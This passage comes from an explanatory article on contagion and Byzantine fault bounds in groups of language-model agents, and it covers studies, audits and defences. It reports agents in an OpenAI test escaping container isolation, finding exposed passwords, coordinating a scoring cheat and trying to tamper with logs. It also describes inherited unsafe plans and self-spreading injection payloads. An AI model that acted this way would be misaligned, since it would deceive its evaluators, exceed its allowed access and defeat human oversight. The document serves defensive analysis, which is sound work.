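The other agents in that study also influenced the faulty ones, which sometimes lost track of their instruction to make errors because they prioritized requests to fix the mistakes.

### When discussion corrects errors

Hussain and Nielbo also measured the benefit of yielding. They gave a model questions it had got wrong alone and showed it four peers who all gave the right answer.

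| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its right answer when all peers are wrong | 75% | 41% | 18% |
| Adopts the right answer when all peers are right | 60% | 70% | 94% |

On SimpleQA, models adopted the group's answer 94% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. An agent can't work out a date or a name it doesn't know, so its peers' claim is the only evidence it has. On such questions, discussion makes an agent about as accurate as its peers, which helps if they are better informed and hurts otherwise.

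Telling a model to be more independent doesn't solve this. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that called for an immediate answer, including one that asked the model to reflect first on its earlier answer. With that prompt, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. The other prompts had similar trade-offs. A confident peer looks the same in the conversation whether it is right or wrong, so a model that is generally warier of its peers also resists valid corrections.

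The exception was working through the question before answering, which helped only where a model could derive the answer itself. On the 20 MMLU subjects of this kind, mainly mathematics and the physical sciences, models kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Neither figure changed much on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo defined the two kinds of subject after seeing the pattern across their datasets, but an independent rater who knew only the written rule sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The result also fits the debate experiment, where mathematics was the only area where most groups improved.

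They expect that looking something up or running a tool would work even better than reasoning, but haven't tested it. In the group of 31, each agent would check the contract itself before reading what agent 7 wrote. That conflicts with the advice for containing payloads, since thirty more agents would be exposed to whatever the supplier hid in the PDF. A separate reader like CaMeL's would avoid this, but if all the agents used the same one, they would all share its mistakes.

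### Herding on a running total

A mistake can spread through a number alone, such as a download count. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab, a well-known experiment on people in which visitors to a website could see how often others had downloaded each song. Their version used 48 new songs and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

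For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's choices. Agents in 16 separate populations of 720 could see how many recommendations each song had so far. Eight of these populations also saw the list sorted by popularity. The agents acted one after another and exchanged no messages.

Every model's recommendations shifted significantly from its independent choices. The average shift, on the researchers' measure of distance, was about nine times as large as among people when only the totals were visible, and four times as large when the list was sorted. Each model's eight populations also drifted towards different favourites. In all 13 models with a sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did.

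In 15 of 16 human populations, the ranking moved closer to the independent one in the second half of the experiment. Among the models, rankings moved both toward and away from the independent one, and the average change was about zero when the list was sorted. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in that condition, but models that herded less didn't reliably move back toward the independent ranking.

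The comparison with people is loose, since the people listened to songs and downloaded them while the agents read lyrics. There is also no correct answer to which song is best, so the experiment measures dependence on others rather than error. But it shows that a fixed format is not enough to keep votes independent. If the 31 agents vote in turn and can see the running total, a few early mistakes can sway the rest even if none of them can write free text. Software can prevent this by collecting all the votes before showing any.

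### Inheriting an unsafe plan

Agents can also take over a plan of action. Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describe how this could turn one agent's deviation into a failure of the whole group. They distinguish three processes:

- Accidental mutation: an agent comes up with an unsafe strategy during legitimate work, for instance to fetch restricted answers instead of solving the problem.
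- Contagion: another agent receives the strategy and continues it.
- Recovery: an affected agent notices and stops, or an operator isolates it.

A mutation that is rare in any one decision can still have a good chance of appearing somewhere in a large group. If each of 1,200 agents makes 500 decisions, and each decision independently has a one in a million chance of producing a mutation, the chance of at least one is 45%. How far it then spreads depends on how readily other agents continue it, which is one part of the reproduction number.

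The 20 scenarios in their experiment include refunds, software releases and medical records. In each, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, one harmful tool, and one that resolves the problem safely. A log outside the agent's control records what it does. The researchers ran every model in three conditions. In the normal condition, it got a legitimate task, in the second it got a harmful request directly, and in the third it got the history of unsafe work described earlier, in which another model had accepted the harmful request and was about to make the harmful tool call.

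| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct harmful request | Harm after an inherited history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The 95% for Qwen3.8-27B is weak evidence about ordinary models, because it ran through the same modified service, with weakened refusals, that the researchers had used to write the unsafe histories. The other three rows are more informative because those models refused many harmful requests but carried out the same requests when they appeared as work already under way. Each model had only one attempt per scenario, so a single scenario accounts for five percentage points.

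A complete but still pending tool call seems to have been the most influential part of the history. When the researchers cut the histories short, DeepSeek did no harm in 60 attempts, though mostly because it timed out or left the task unresolved. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 attempts where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where the history ended mid-text. Software that hands work from one agent to another could therefore drop pending actions and make the new agent request permission again. Nobody has yet tested whether this would be enough to prevent the harm.

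The experiment is an imperfect test of error contagion. Its histories contain an openly harmful request, which an honest agent's mistake would not, and the model receives them as its own past rather than as another agent's message. Wu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested a single handover rather than a chain, all the histories came from one model, and zero harmful outcomes in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. They also did not measure how often agents come up with such strategies on their own in real work.

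### Channels between supposedly separate runs

Errors also need a route to spread, and agents may have one even if nobody meant them to work together. Companies often test agents by running many copies in parallel, each with its own task and container. Wu and colleagues examined 14 such setups in public software and tried some of the possible routes.

In mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents, two containers joined the same default network. Researchers started a small service in one and read its contents from the other, using only the commands available to the agents. Turning off the second container's network access prevented this. Another program, Harbor, gave each run its own network, and the same attempt failed. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, two attempts at the same task shared a working folder, so one could overwrite the other's files. Some tests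 of web-browsing agents use the same website accounts in every run, so text left there could reach a later run.

No model took part in these checks, and the researchers supplied the other container's address. The audit shows that a route was open in some setups, but not that an agent would find or use it.

### The message boards of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks when agents in separate containers began to communicate. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did so through an internal service that gave them controlled access to software packages. From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the public internet, where they found exposed passwords for Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models and data) and other services.

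The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, they developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then coordinated for days on ways to make the scoring program accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs. Wu and colleagues cite the investigation as finding more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

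This is much better evidence that strategies spread between agents than any laboratory test, since the agents shared their methods in writing without being told to. But 700 out of 1,200 isn't an infection rate, because the agents faced the same kind of task and the same scoring program, and some may have found the same shortcut independently. The other 500 may have refused, or may never have read the relevant messages. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need to know what each agent had read before it changed its approach.

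How the agents found one another is also unclear. Wu and colleagues suggest that they may have shared the board's location through an unnoticed channel, but also that shared instructions, independent discovery or information on the public web could explain it. OpenAI's summary attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. That attribution does not explain why the model behaved as it did. An early report in The Decoder said the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the test, whereas Greenblatt's later summary describes efforts to deceive the scoring program. The Decoder also reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

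The second episode involved DSEWiki, a public wiki. Wu and colleagues cite a forensic report by the Nightingale Collective, which found about 18,000 posts there by agents that described themselves as OpenAI systems. The posts included answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. A wiki keeps its posts after the agents that wrote them have stopped running, so a strategy could reach an agent that started days later. The number of posts doesn't measure how many agents read or acted on them.

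### Does a misled agent count towards f?

A member has a Byzantine fault if it departs from the protocol, whatever its intentions, so whether an error counts as a fault depends on what the protocol requires of that member.

Suppose each agent supplies only its honest opinion, and ordinary software does the rest. An agent that believed agent 7 is then a correct member with a wrong opinion, and it doesn't count toward the ten faults. Even if agent 7 misled twenty of the others, all the honest agents would still reach the same decision, but that decision could be to pay a supplier that never passed an audit. The protocol's other guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when all the honest agents start with the same value.

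If the protocol requires the right answer, a misled agent is faulty. Castro and Liskov's servers, for example, are deterministic, so one that returns a different result has failed, whatever the reason. A client that accepts any result returned by eleven members would accept a mistake shared by eleven well-meaning agents.

A designer can count Byzantine and misled agents separately. Suppose the protocol gives every honest agent the same list of all 31 votes, and each then applies the majority rule. The lists match as long as no more than ten agents are Byzantine. The majority is right only if at least 16 votes are right, so the Byzantine and misled agents together can't exceed 15. If ten agents are Byzantine, up to five others can be misled.

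The formula for mixed faults gives a similar trade-off for estimates, such as a fair price. A misled agent that sends everyone the same wrong number counts twice in that formula, and a Byzantine agent counts three times. A group of 31 agents can therefore tolerate seven misled agents if five others are Byzantine, but none if ten are.

These counts apply when a misled agent still reports honestly and tells everyone the same thing. An agent that has adopted an unsafe plan may not do so. Although no outsider had compromised them, the agents on OpenAI's board tried to tamper with logs. An agreement protocol among 1,200 members tolerates up to 399 Byzantine members, fewer than the 700 or so that joined the attack.

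## Can a fixed bound on faulty agents be justified?

The designer of the group of 31 chose f = 10 because that is the most a Byzantine protocol of that size can tolerate. The formula doesn't predict how many agents an attacker will infect. A sceptic could argue that contagion rules out any such number:

1. Byzantine guarantees hold only while at most f members are faulty.
2. One compromised agent can compromise others.
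3. The members share models and prompts, so a payload that works on one tends to work on many.
4. Nothing in the protocol stops the spread.

Therefore nobody can assume any f below n.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* makes a shorter version of this argument. It also credits Jo and Park with proving that language-model agents need new verification methods, but their paper, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, presents a voting design and experiments and contains no such proof.

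### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true, but less follows from it than some papers suggest. The proofs of classical Byzantine fault tolerance allow coordinated faults up to the declared number, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, and *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) both point out. Ten agents that fail at the same moment for the same reason are therefore within the limit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) claims instead that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, which would exclude 31 copies of one model from the start. Castro and Liskov did assume independence, but only to make it believable that the number of failures would stay within the limit.

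Premise 2 holds for some payloads and some models. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and 100% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model, largely because infected assistants often left the goal out of what they wrote. A chain of infections had a 71% chance of continuing for another hop with Luna and a 98% chance with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 71%, about one chain in eight continues for six more hops.

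None of the payloads in the chain experiment infected Claude Sonnet 4.6. Papadopoulos and colleagues think that it and stronger Claude models behave as if their instructions always included the warning against self-propagating ideas. They add that a payload built on a jailbreak might get a model to ignore such a warning.

Good evidence supports premise 3, though it comes from ordinary mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gave pairs of agents the same missions and counted serious failures. With the same model in both roles, one agent failed 39.4% of missions and the other 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed the same mission 14.6% of the time, but they did so 36.3% of the time. The failures also coincided when neither agent saw the other's output, so they can't all have spread from one agent to the other.

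If a payload infects either almost none or almost all of the 31 copies, the choice of f hardly matters, because 31 infected agents exceed a limit of ten as well as a limit of one. He and Yu (2026) prove a version of this for wrong votes in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. If a common cause makes every copy of a model approve the same bad request, and the copies have enough votes to pass it, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of that cause, however many copies are added.

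Premise 4 describes a design choice. Classical protocols specify how members exchange and count messages, and a designer can also restrict messages to bare votes, which can't carry a payload. Free text can also do harm without infecting anyone. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) notes that a malicious member can sway others through framing and selective disclosure.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a payload that can spread may still die out after infecting three agents. The argument also needs the premise that the spread will pass any limit before something stops it. The four premises would still show that a designer can't get f from n alone and has to give a separate reason why infections will stay below f.

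### Four defences in the group of 31

A designer could try to supply that reason in four ways: keep transmission below the epidemic threshold, isolate agents from each other, reset them faster than the infection grows, or use different models. Here is one version of each for the group of 31:

- Few readers: each agent's free text reaches only four others.
- Separate groups: the agents work in six groups of five, with one agent alone, and exchange only votes between groups.
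- Fast resets: every agent can write to every other, but the operator restores all of them to a clean state after each round.
- Seven models: every agent can write to every other, but no more than five run the same model.

The first three groups use a single model. The table shows how often more than ten agents become infected after one agent adopts the payload, assuming each infected agent sends the payload once to every agent it can reach.

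| Payload | Few readers | Separate groups | Fast resets | Seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infects each reader with a 10% chance, independently | At most 1 in 600 | Never | 1 in 2,200 | 19 in 20 |
| Infects every agent that runs the first agent's model, and no others | Always | Never | Always | Never |
| Infects every agent that reads it | Always | Never | Always | Always |

Separate groups do best because their limit on faulty agents doesn't depend on how well the payload works. The other three defences rely on an estimate of the payload's effectiveness, which an attacker may be able to exceed.

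Keeping transmission below the threshold works as a defence only if R stays below 1 for the best payload an attacker can find. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates R as the chance of success per hop times the number of readers. On a forum where every agent reads every post, R was above 1 for even the most resistant model in its data once there were more than ten agents. That implies a chance of about 10% per reader, so R would be about 3 for 31 agents. The true R may be lower, because an agent that obeys an injection may not pass it on.

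With 30 readers per agent, R is below 1 only if the chance of infecting each reader is below 3.3%. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need to see about 90 independent attempts fail in a row. The attempts must come from attackers who revise their text, and an attempt should count as a success only if the agent also passes the payload on. The result covers only payloads like the ones tested. With four readers and a 10% chance, R is 0.4, but the "1 in 600" in the table also holds only if agents adopt the payload independently.

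Isolation assumes that the designer knows every route between agents. It limits the damage from each poisoned document, so the total depends on how many groups receive one. Two documents in different groups can infect ten agents, which is the limit, and a third document in another group could raise the total to 15. If the supplier's PDF goes to every group, separating the groups does not help.

An operator can test for unknown routes by planting a new random string in one agent's files as a harmless marker and looking for it elsewhere. Wu and colleagues used such markers in their container tests, and all three arrived unchanged. This kind of test can prove that a route exists, but not that there are no others.

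Resetting agents to limit the infection assumes that each reset removes every copy of the payload and that the infection can't spread to more than ten agents before the next reset. The second assumption fails if one message can infect every agent. An operator could test both assumptions by deliberately infecting one agent in a test group.

The resets have to cover shared documents too. In one run from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections.

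Using different models and prompts as a defence assumes that few payloads work on several models. Seven models, with at most five agents on each, would keep the group within its limit if a payload worked on any two of them, but not if it worked on three. With four models, a payload that worked on two could infect 15 or 16 agents. AgentWorm worked on all five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a group using those five would have no guaranteed bound.

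Models from different companies also tend to fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the link between two agents' failures was weakest when the agents used models from different vendors and worked separately, but the odds ratio was still about 18. At that ratio, an agent that fails 10% of the time when the other succeeds would fail about 67% of the time when the other fails. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives some likely causes: agents on different base models usually share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data.

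Ordinary software has the same problem. *PatchyBFT* (2026), which uses language models to write varied versions of fault-tolerant programs, describes achieving fault independence in practice as an open question. Ethereum is one of very few widely used systems with several independently written versions of the agreement protocol itself.

To check a mixed group, a tester should run every payload against every model and record the largest number of agents that any one payload infects. Measuring how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough because, as He and Yu point out, two groups can have the same pairwise correlation but very different chances of a rare event in which many members fail at once.

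### Limits for a period of time

A designer can also bound the number of faulty agents per period instead of over the whole run, as Castro and Liskov do with their window of vulnerability. With an infection, the bound for each period depends on how many agents are still infected when the previous period ends.

If the transmission rate is 0.5 and the operator resets the 31 agents every three cycles, the number of infected agents grows by a factor of about 3.4 between resets. If a reset misses two infected agents, there will be about seven by the next one. If it misses three, there will be about ten, which leaves no margin under a bound of ten. Each reset has to clean more than 70% of the infected agents to keep their number from growing. A designer who claims "at most ten in any three cycles" therefore has to measure how many infected agents survive a reset, as well as how fast the payload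 spreads.

### Limits with a probability attached

A probabilistic bound allows a small chance, δ, that the number of faulty agents exceeds f. In the group where each agent has four readers and each reader has a 10% chance of infection, f = 7 is enough for δ = 1%, counting the first infected agent. For δ = 0.1%, f would have to be 12, which is more faulty agents than a group of 31 can tolerate.

These chances are per outbreak. About one outbreak in 600 infects more than ten agents, so if a poisoned document infects an agent every week, the chance of at least one such outbreak within a year is about 8%. If a payload works on either every copy of the model or none, and one in ten payloads works, the chance of exceeding f is 10% for every f from 1 to 30, so no choice of f meets a 1% target.

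He and Yu develop a probabilistic bound for agents that follow the voting protocol but approve something they shouldn't. In their example, several validators inspect a request to give a software account write access, and all sign and vote correctly. They approve the request although it breaks a rule that keeps two systems separate. He and Yu keep f as a worst-case limit on Byzantine members and add two measured limits:

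- e is the number of other members that may wrongly approve the same bad request, except with probability δ.
- u is the number of other members whose support may be missing for a good request, for instance because they reject it or answer too late, again except with a small probability.

If a decision needs q approvals from n members, their conditions are

q > f + e, q > (n + f)/2, and q ≤ n − f − u.

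The first condition stops a bad request from passing, the second prevents two conflicting decisions, and the third lets a good request pass. The table uses the smallest q that prevents conflicting decisions in the group of 31.

| Byzantine members (f) | Approvals needed (q) | Wrong approvals by others that the group can tolerate (e) | Missing approvals from others that it can tolerate (u) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
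| 0 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 0 |

In a group of 31 agents with f at its maximum of ten, a good request passes only if all 21 non-faulty agents approve it. Language models rarely agree that reliably, so a realistic f is smaller than ten even without contagion.

How an infected agent is counted in this table depends on what the software lets it do. If a program collects the votes, an infected agent can only vote wrongly, so it counts towards e and u instead of f. The first row then applies, and the limit is 15, the same as in a simple majority vote.

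He and Yu treat e and u as measurements that go out of date. A group has to estimate them on test cases with known answers, use the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, and repeat the tests, typically every 30 days. A new model version or a change to the agents' tools or sources of information immediately invalidates the estimate. They also warn that an average over ordinary requests means little if an attacker can choose the requests. For example, a supplier who has studied the model will send the rare document that fools it.

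Their theorems assume a fixed Byzantine set, so they don't cover infection during the vote. A designer could extend the method by starting many outbreaks with the attacker's best payloads, counting the agents infected before voting ends in each, and using a high percentile of those counts as the bound on faulty agents.

### After the limit has been passed

The protocol can't detect an eleventh infected agent, so a program outside it has to monitor for signs of one. Markets offer one model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that when honest agents amplify something harmful in a shared channel, the remedy is a control on the channel, like the circuit breakers that halt trading during a crash.

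In the group of 31, a program could stop delivering free text as soon as three agents' instruction files differ from the signed copy. It would then have about three cycles before the infection reached ten agents at a transmission rate of 0.5, and less than one cycle at a rate of 3. The program would miss a payload that stays in memory files or in the current context.

When an estimate expires or an audit finds a bad approval, He and Yu's fallback is to require more approvals or ask people to decide. With f = 5, the number of approvals required could rise from 19 to 26. The higher threshold helps if a few agents have made the same mistake, but if the payload has infected all 31 agents, they can supply 26 approvals as easily as 19, and only the human decision helps.

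A self-stabilizing record of votes can recover once the number of faulty agents falls back within the limit f, but this recovery doesn't reverse a payment. The group therefore needs a delay between approval and payment that is longer than the time it takes to detect an infection. With that delay, the justification for f can be weaker, because the group can still correct a mistake until the money is paid.

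### How published designs choose f

Most published designs take f from the classical theorems or from an assumption about how many members are honest. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the rule n ≥ 3f + 1 to AI components by analogy. Some other designs try to tolerate more faulty members than the rule allows, or weight members' votes. The table covers four designs from 2025 and 2026, starting with Jo and Park's DecentLLMs. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), agents take turns writing parts of one answer so that honest agents can influence the reasoning before it is complete.

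| Design | How it chooses f | What voting members read from others | What it tested as a faulty member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DecentLLMs | Assumes an honest majority among the agents that answer and among those that score | The full text of every answer, then only scores | Answers with inserted advertisements or altered numbers, and rigged scores |
| *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* | Tests up to six faulty members of seven | Neighbours' answers, with confidence scores | A weaker model |
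| *The Consensus Trap* | Aims to survive a corrupted majority | The answer so far, including parts by corrupted agents | An agent with a fixed harmful instruction in its private prompt |
| He and Yu | Takes f as given and adds measured limits on wrong and missing votes | Nothing, since each validator gets a separate package and returns a structured vote | (theory only) |

None of these tests lets one member's text infect another, so they don't show whether the bound f would hold in a group where that can happen.

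DecentLLMs limits contagion better than most systems, although Jo and Park designed it for other reasons. The agents that write answers don't communicate with each other, and the agents that score them exchange only numbers, so a payload can spread only from a writer to the scorers. But it reaches every scorer. In Jo and Park's experiment with 15 scorers, the system chose a good answer with up to six rigged scorers and a malicious one with seven. If one infected writer put a payload in its answer and seven scorers obeyed it, the attacker would win, even though the designer had counted only one faulty agent.

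The six faulty agents in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* ran a weaker model than the one honest agent (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4o-mini) and were not hostile. The agents answered ten questions per topic, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Each agent then adopted a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident. In one version, with all seven agents linked, this raised the share of correct agents from one in seven to all seven.

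The same rule would let one infected agent with a high confidence score change the other six agents' answers. In the version where agents state their own confidence, an attacker only has to write a high number. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises this reliance on honest self-reports and has the receiving agent judge each answer instead. It limits how many faulty neighbours each agent may have, which suits a sparse network better than a limit for the whole group. But the receiver still has to read the neighbour's answer to judge it, so a payload in the answer can infect the receiver.

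*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to members that answered well and behaved honestly in the previous round. This works against a member that is consistently bad, but a member that was reliable until it read a payload enters the next vote with all the weight it has earned. Members also receive each other's answers, so the payload could spread through those answers to the rest of the group.

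Choosing a valid f doesn't guarantee agreement if the models run the protocol themselves. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents prompted to reach agreement could fail well within the limit of n ≥ 3f + 1, where classical algorithms are certain to succeed. That guarantee applies to members that carry out a specified algorithm, and a prompt doesn't ensure that a model will do so.
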